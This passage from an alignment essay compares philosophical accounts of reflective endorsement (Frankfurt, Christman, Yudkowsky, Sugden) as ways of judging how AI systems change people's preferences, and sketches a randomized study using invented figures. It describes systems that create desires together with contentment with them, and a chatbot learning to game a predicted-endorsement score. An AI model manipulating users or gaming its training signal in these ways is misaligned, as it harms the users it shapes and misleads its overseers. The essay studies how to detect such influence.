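Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct objective, and that designers will have to choose between adding value only where it is unambiguous and deciding which influences are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of what to do when preferences change. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because one training objective can affect everyone who uses a system, while a friend's bad advice affects only a few people.

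### Judging the path as well as the outcome

In a related approach, Kanwal and Tran aim to regulate how an AI influences changes in someone's preferences over time, rather than to satisfy the preferences she has at any one time. They also separate preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and broad values. A feed could change what a person clicks on this evening without affecting her values. A DR-MDP would capture that difference only if its designers built it into θ.

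They want these paths to be reflectively endorsed, and also coherent, grounded in good evidence and protected against manipulation. The extra conditions are necessary because their formal limit on how dissatisfied a person may be uses that person's final preferences, so it would not by itself protect Bob, who ends up pleased. But someone then has to decide what counts as manipulation and good evidence, and the formal objective was supposed to replace such judgments.

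Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that the DR-MDP's reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), values the AI's action and its effect on the world, but not the change from one cognitive state to another. The man who took a wine course could score every lesson highly and still regret losing his taste for cheap wine. To record that regret directly, the reward function would have to include θ′, his cognitive state after the change, as well as θ, his state before it.

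## What an endorsement-based target has to measure

An endorsement-based target allows a system to change people only in ways they would endorse on reflection. To test a system against this target, developers need to decide what to ask people, when to ask them and what they should know when they answer. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire a person's own, and their accounts require different measurements.

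### Approving of a desire one has now

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt observes that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order one. Frankfurt focuses on second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

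Frankfurt compares three drug addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. The willing addict is delighted with his, and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third, whom he calls a wanton, doesn't care whether the craving is what moves him. All three take the drug, so you could not tell them apart from a record of how much they take.

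On this account, a researcher would ask about a preference the person has now and would not need to know how she got it. The question has to be whether she wants the preference to decide what she does, because only that measures a volition. Frankfurt describes a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, but who doesn't want to take it. He would say yes to "Do you want to have this desire?" and no to "Do you want it to decide what you do?" The survey also needs an option for people who have never considered the matter, since a forced yes or no would record a view the wanton doesn't have.

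Frankfurt's account explains how someone can do what she wants and still feel that she is acting against her will. It also lets her judge which desires she wants to act on. But he sets almost no conditions on how people form these volitions, and he allows that they may be capricious. In a footnote, he considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and concludes that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. That may be right about responsibility, which was Frankfurt's concern, but an alignment target based on his account would not rule out a recommender that creates both a craving and contentment with it. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, objects more generally that higher-order desires may themselves come from indoctrination or manipulation.

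In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asks why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire, when a person might not care which of her second-order desires wins. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to consider desires of a still higher order.

Watson thinks people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. He suggests that a person's values are the ends and principles that she would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. A researcher who followed him would ask the invented news reader what she thinks is worth reading. Her answer would resemble the ideal preferences that Khambatta and colleagues measured.

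### Accepting a desire after learning where it came from

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman makes the history of a desire part of the test for whether it is autonomous. He imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she has forgotten. Her devotion is not autonomous if she would disavow it on learning this. Disavowing it means feeling alienated from it, which is stronger than mild regret. She would experience it as a constraint and want to reject it, change it and resist its effects.

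The test is hypothetical because most people never examine their desires this way. A study can approximate it by telling people how one of their preferences arose, giving them time to think, and asking whether they now reject that preference.

In Christman's account, the person judges the trait in light of its history, not the history alone. Someone may think her upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave her. An earlier version of his account, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, comes closer to a judgment of the change itself. There, the test is whether the person resisted the desire's development, or would have resisted it if she had been paying attention.

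Both versions require disclosure, but the earlier one measures whether people endorse the change and the later one whether they endorse the result, so the same person can pass one and fail the other. The woman who kept her opinion on nuclear power but was angry that her feed had left out the other side passes the later version. She may fail the earlier one, because she might well have resisted if she had noticed the omission at the time.

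Christman also requires less than wholehearted approval, since people can have mixed feelings about a trait without being alienated from it. Suppose that, after disclosure, 50 of 100 people approve of their new preference, 30 have mixed feelings and 20 reject it. The endorsement rate is 50% if only approval counts and 80% if mixed feelings count too. Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, criticizes Christman for replacing identification with this weaker condition, so researchers should report the three groups separately.

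Christman's account can detect a system that makes people content with what it did to them, provided they would object once they knew. Its main difficulty is that reflection can go wrong. Christman discusses Jude, in Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but persuades himself on reflection that he feels only a friend's concern for a relative. Reflection can also damage what it examines. If a woman tells her partner that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship, the partner may be shaken even if she has decided to stay.

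Psychologists have found more systematic errors. People tend to credit themselves for successes, blame circumstances for failures, and look for flaws in unflattering evidence about themselves. Christman replies that his test doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. In politics, people have the authority to speak for their own values even if they aren't the best judges of their own minds. That authority is a good reason for researchers to ask people about their values, but it doesn't make their answers accurate descriptions of their motives.

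He excludes reflection under conditions that guarantee a particular answer, such as intimidation or an education that discouraged questions. An AI system could create such a condition by shaping a preference and then guiding the person's reflection on it.

### What a better-informed self would want

Even after disclosure, a person may lack information or skills that would change her judgment. Idealized accounts ask what she would want if she had them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred wants in the sense that matters for helping him, which is box B.

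Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, a future superintelligence would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, describes three ways to improve an individual's judgment: knowing more, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better.

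The argument for such a standard is that people ask for things on mistaken assumptions, and giving them exactly what they request can be unhelpful. But nobody can observe the wishes of a person who doesn't exist. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, and offers three informal quantities for judging how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.
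- Spread is how unpredictable the volition is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself. Someone is muddled about a banana if she wouldn't want it once she had it, but would complain if she didn't get it.

Researchers could measure something close to each of these in ordinary people. For short distances, they can explain the facts and see whether the person agrees. To look for spread, they could randomly assign similar people to learn about the same issue in different ways, such as with the arguments in a different order or from a different teacher. If the groups reach different conclusions, there may be no single answer to what an informed person would want. To look for muddle, they could ask the exposed and unexposed groups whether each would prefer the other's condition.

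Yudkowsky thinks people who help each other should stay close to what the other person currently wants, because people predict each other's wishes poorly and are too ready to interfere in each other's lives. If someone has heard the helper's argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that decision. Even for a superintelligence, he would demand much more certainty before acting on the wishes of a predicted self far removed from the current person than before heeding that self's warning about regret. A developer could adopt the same asymmetry, using predicted regret to block a change but not using predicted gratitude to justify one.

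One objection is that people's extrapolated wishes may not converge. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical simulation will turn out. Teaching the hunter-gatherer everything the computer scientist knows might inform his original wishes or replace them. Arbital proposes that the AI should leave a matter alone where people's extrapolated wishes disagree, as they might about pizza toppings. It also describes coherent extrapolated volition as too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a highly capable AI, partly because even "know more" is hard to define and involves value judgments.

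### Doubts about the standard itself

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have a consistent set of preferences that would emerge if their errors were removed. Suppose a woman in a cafeteria chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. Giving her more information and self-control might not reveal which she really prefers, because the display may affect what she feels like eating without causing any mistake in her reasoning.

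Sugden would rather judge an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people to get whatever they turn out to want. To apply this to a feed, researchers would record what else users could have chosen and how easily they could leave. This avoids speculation about ideal selves, but it would miss a system that leaves every option open while changing which ones people want.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether preferences should be the target at all. It proposes holding AI systems to standards that suit their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and that the affected people have negotiated and agreed on. Clients can similarly hold an accountant to professional standards without working out what they themselves would want after ideal reflection. Checking a system's conduct against such standards would be easier than establishing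 endorsement. However, a system might follow every agreed rule and still change people in ways they reject, because nobody anticipated the change when writing the rules.

| Account | Question | What researchers need | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Do you want this desire to decide what you do? | A judgment of a present preference | A system can produce both the desire and the approval |
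| Christman | Knowing how this preference arose, do you reject it? | A judgment after disclosure, without distorted reflection | People misjudge themselves, and reflection can disturb what it examines |
| Yudkowsky | What would you want if you knew more and had thought longer? | A prediction, which explanation can test only at short distances | Informed people may not converge |
| Sugden | What else could you have chosen? | A record of people's options and how easily they could leave | Influence can change what people want without removing options |
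| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Did the system meet the standards agreed for its role? | An audit of its conduct, and evidence of the agreement | A permitted action can still cause a change people reject |

Only the first three are versions of an endorsement-based target. Of these, Christman's is the most practical starting point because it addresses a weakness in Frankfurt's and describes a kind of reflection that a study can approximate reasonably well.

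### A standard for reliance on Claude

At least one AI company already uses the language of reflective endorsement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behavior the company wants from Claude. Under this document, reliance is acceptable if a person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support.

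The passage doesn't specify what the person should know when she reflects. It also adds a second standard besides endorsement, that Claude should be cautious where it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest. The two standards can conflict if someone endorses a dependence that is bad for her.

Ratings and usage figures would not test whether Claude meets the reliance standard. Askell and colleagues hope that people will leave conversations feeling better off, but a user can feel better off today and later object to how much she has come to depend on Claude. They also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds real value to their lives and not out of compulsion. A count of return visits does not separate those who return for the value from those who return compulsively.

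A better test would follow people who use Claude to write code. After six months, they would see a summary of the work they had given Claude and try a similar task without help. They would then say whether they were content with how much they relied on it. The unaided task matters because they may not know which skills they have lost or never acquired. Researchers could randomly assign some users to a version that explains its code, to find out whether the ordinary version had affected those skills.

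For emotional support, the equivalent would be to measure how much time people spend with friends and family, compared with similar people who don't use Claude this way. If Claude had reduced that time, users would need to know that before judging their reliance on it.

The constitution also asks Claude to make a prediction during the conversation, before the user has reflected. Researchers could record whether Claude gave finished code or offered to teach, then compare this with what each user later said they had wanted. They would need to follow both groups, because a study of only the users who got finished code would find those who had wanted to learn but miss those who had wanted code and got a lesson instead.

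### What surveys and behavior still contribute

Asking people whether they endorse a change is of little use until researchers know that one has occurred. Many participants in the writing-assistant experiments didn't notice their opinions changing. Repeated surveys can detect such changes, and behavioral records can detect new habits that nobody thought to ask about. Both methods identify changes worth asking about, but neither can show that people approve of them.

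Behavior can also test whether a professed endorsement is genuine. Watson argues that if a supposed value never inclined a person to act in suitable circumstances, that would count as evidence that she doesn't hold it. Suppose a woman says she rejects her habit of watching short videos for two hours a night. If the app offers a simple setting to limit them and she ignores it for months, she may not have meant it.

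But the unwilling addict also keeps taking the drug, so researchers who treated every failure to stop as proof of approval would classify him as willing. Unlike a willing addict, he tries to stop. The most informative behavior is therefore a choice made ahead of time, when the temptation is weaker. Researchers could ask the woman on Sunday morning whether she wants the app to block the videos on weekday evenings. If she accepts, her choice supports what she said, even if she later watches something else. If she declines, they should ask why, since she may need the app in the evenings for messages.

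The same check works for endorsement. A man who says he approves of his new interest in politics should be willing, at least sometimes, to pursue it after his feed stops showing him political content. This would be weak evidence of where the interest came from, but it would help show whether his approval was more than a polite answer.

### Separating AI-caused changes from ordinary ones

People who never used a system have no AI-caused change to judge, but their opinions still drift because of news, friends and experience, and they can say whether they endorse those changes. Their answers make it possible to estimate how people judge the changes a system caused.

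In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to use a chatbot for three months and another 2,000 not to. They count people as having shifted if their opinion of nuclear power becomes clearly more favorable, then ask those people whether they endorse the shift.

| | Exposed | Unexposed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 800 (40%) | 500 (25%) | 300 |
| Shifted and endorsed the shift | 560 (70% of shifters) | 425 (85% of shifters) | 135 |

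It would be natural to report that 70% of people endorsed the chatbot's influence. But many of the 800 would have shifted anyway. The estimate for the others requires two assumptions: that the chatbot stopped nobody from shifting, and that exposed people who would have shifted anyway endorse their shifts at the same 85% rate as unexposed shifters. Then

endorsement among AI-caused shifts = (0.40 × 0.70 − 0.25 × 0.85) / (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.0675 / 0.15 = 45%.

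More than half of the people whose opinions the chatbot changed do not endorse the change, even though most exposed shifters do. With 2,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the share who endorse it runs from about 33% to 57%, provided the assumptions hold. The 85% endorsement rate without a chatbot is also a useful benchmark, because people reject some changes in their opinions even then.

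The table shows what happens when one assumption fails and the other holds.

| Change to the assumptions | Endorsement among AI-caused shifts |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| The chatbot stops 5 people in 100 from shifting | 55% |
| The chatbot stops 10 people in 100 from shifting | 61% |
| Exposed people who would have shifted anyway endorse at 75% | 62% |
| Exposed people who would have shifted anyway endorse at 95% | 28% |

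The first assumption would fail if the chatbot annoyed some people so much that they kept an opinion they would otherwise have changed. In that case, the chatbot would have caused more of the exposed shifters' changes than the assumption implies. Researchers can look for groups in which exposure reduced shifting. If 20% of people who distrusted AI at the start shifted with the chatbot and 30% shifted without it, the assumption is false for them. Finding no such group wouldn't prove the assumption true, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot.

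The result is more sensitive to the second assumption. Raising the assumed endorsement rate among people who would have shifted anyway by one percentage point lowers the result by about 1.7 points. If researchers make no assumption about that rate, the data are compatible with any result from 20% to 100%.

The rates will probably differ. People who learn that a chatbot argued for nuclear power may reject a shift in their opinion even if they would have made it without the chatbot. The chatbot may also have given people better reasons for their opinion, or made them more inclined to approve of whatever they think.

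Researchers can check this assumption in a group that shifted at the same rate with and without the chatbot. Suppose that, among people who already followed energy news closely, 60% of those with the chatbot shifted and 60% of those without it did. If the chatbot stopped nobody from shifting, it didn't cause any of the shifts either, so if the assumption holds, both sets of shifters should endorse their shifts equally often. If 85% of those without the chatbot endorse the shift and only 75% of those with it do, exposure or the disclosure has changed how people judge shifts they would have made anyway. Applying the 75% to the whole sample raises the estimate from 45% to 62%, although people who follow energy news may not be typical.

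The calculation also limits what researchers can honestly disclose. Under the first assumption, the chatbot caused 300 of the 800 shifts, or 37.5%, but nobody knows which ones. A researcher therefore can't tell any one person that the chatbot changed her mind, but he can tell her what it argued, what it left out, and that roughly three in eight people who shifted while using it would not have shifted otherwise.

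### A study design

A study of this kind could recruit 4,000 people who have never used the chatbot regularly. Before the study begins, they would state their opinions and describe what they consider acceptable ways for those opinions to change. One person might be happy to change her view because she learned new facts, but not because an adviser hid the other side. Since answering these questions can affect people, the researchers would skip them for a randomly chosen quarter of each group.

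Half of the participants would then use the chatbot for three months, and the other half would not. At the end, everyone would receive an account of what they had read on the subject during that time. For chatbot users, the account would include what the chatbot had argued for, which facts it had omitted and how often it appeared to change people's minds.

The researchers would randomly choose half of each group to answer the endorsement questions before seeing this account, and the other half to answer afterward. The first half's answers would provide the measure for Frankfurt's theory, and the second half's the measure for Christman's. Because each person would answer only once, nobody would have to defend an earlier answer. Splitting the groups would make the estimates less precise. With 1,000 people per group in each comparison, the confidence interval in the invented example would widen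 to between 28% and 62%.

An interviewer who doesn't know the participant's group would lead the reflection, with no help from the chatbot. Participants would see the best arguments on both sides and have time to think. The interviewer would avoid asking why they hold their opinion, because the choice blindness experiments suggest that giving reasons for an attitude can strengthen it. There would be three questions:

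1. Do you want this opinion to guide what you do?
2. Do you accept, reject or have mixed feelings about the opinion?
3. Do you approve of how you came to hold it?

It would help if the third question offered a specific alternative, such as a chatbot that had presented both sides. Kanwal and Tran similarly define dissatisfaction by whether a person looking back would prefer a readily available revision of what happened.

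Six months later, the researchers would contact everyone again, including people who had stopped using the chatbot. They would repeat the questions and give participants a chance to act on their opinions, for instance by choosing which campaign emails to receive over the next month.

| Part of the design | Fault it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Standards recorded beforehand | The system may have shaped the standards people use to judge it | Early standards may be uninformed, and other systems may have shaped them |
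| Randomized comparison group | Opinions drift without the system | Individual effects stay hidden, and the 45% calculation needs both assumptions |
| Disclosure | People may approve only because they don't know how they changed | Learning about the influence may make people reject sound changes |
| Reflection without the system | The system could steer the verdict | Interviewers and the choice of arguments can steer it too |
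| Follow-up of judgment and behavior | Approval may be momentary, and regret may come late or go unreported | People drop out, and later events change their minds |

If people's later verdicts conflict with the standards they recorded, researchers should report both and ask what changed. A person may have learned that her old standard was too strict, or the chatbot may have led her to relax it. Using only her old standard would not allow for her having learned more about what makes a change of mind good, but if researchers used only the new one, the chatbot would again be judged by approval it may have shaped.

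This design doesn't reveal what an ideally informed self would want, but running the interviews in two formats would show whether endorsement depends on the format. If 80% of people endorse a change after one kind of reflection and 50% after another, developers have to decide which kind of reflection is better, and they can't determine that from the participants' answers.

The study would also be too slow and expensive to repeat for every change to a chatbot, so developers would probably train a model to predict its results and use the predictions to train the chatbot. The chatbot could then learn to produce answers that score well but that people wouldn't endorse. To detect this, the developers would need to keep a separate group of participants whose verdicts never enter training, and compare those verdicts with the predictions. This check would become less reliable with use, because developers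 who repeatedly choose whichever version does best with the separate group are optimizing for its approval too.
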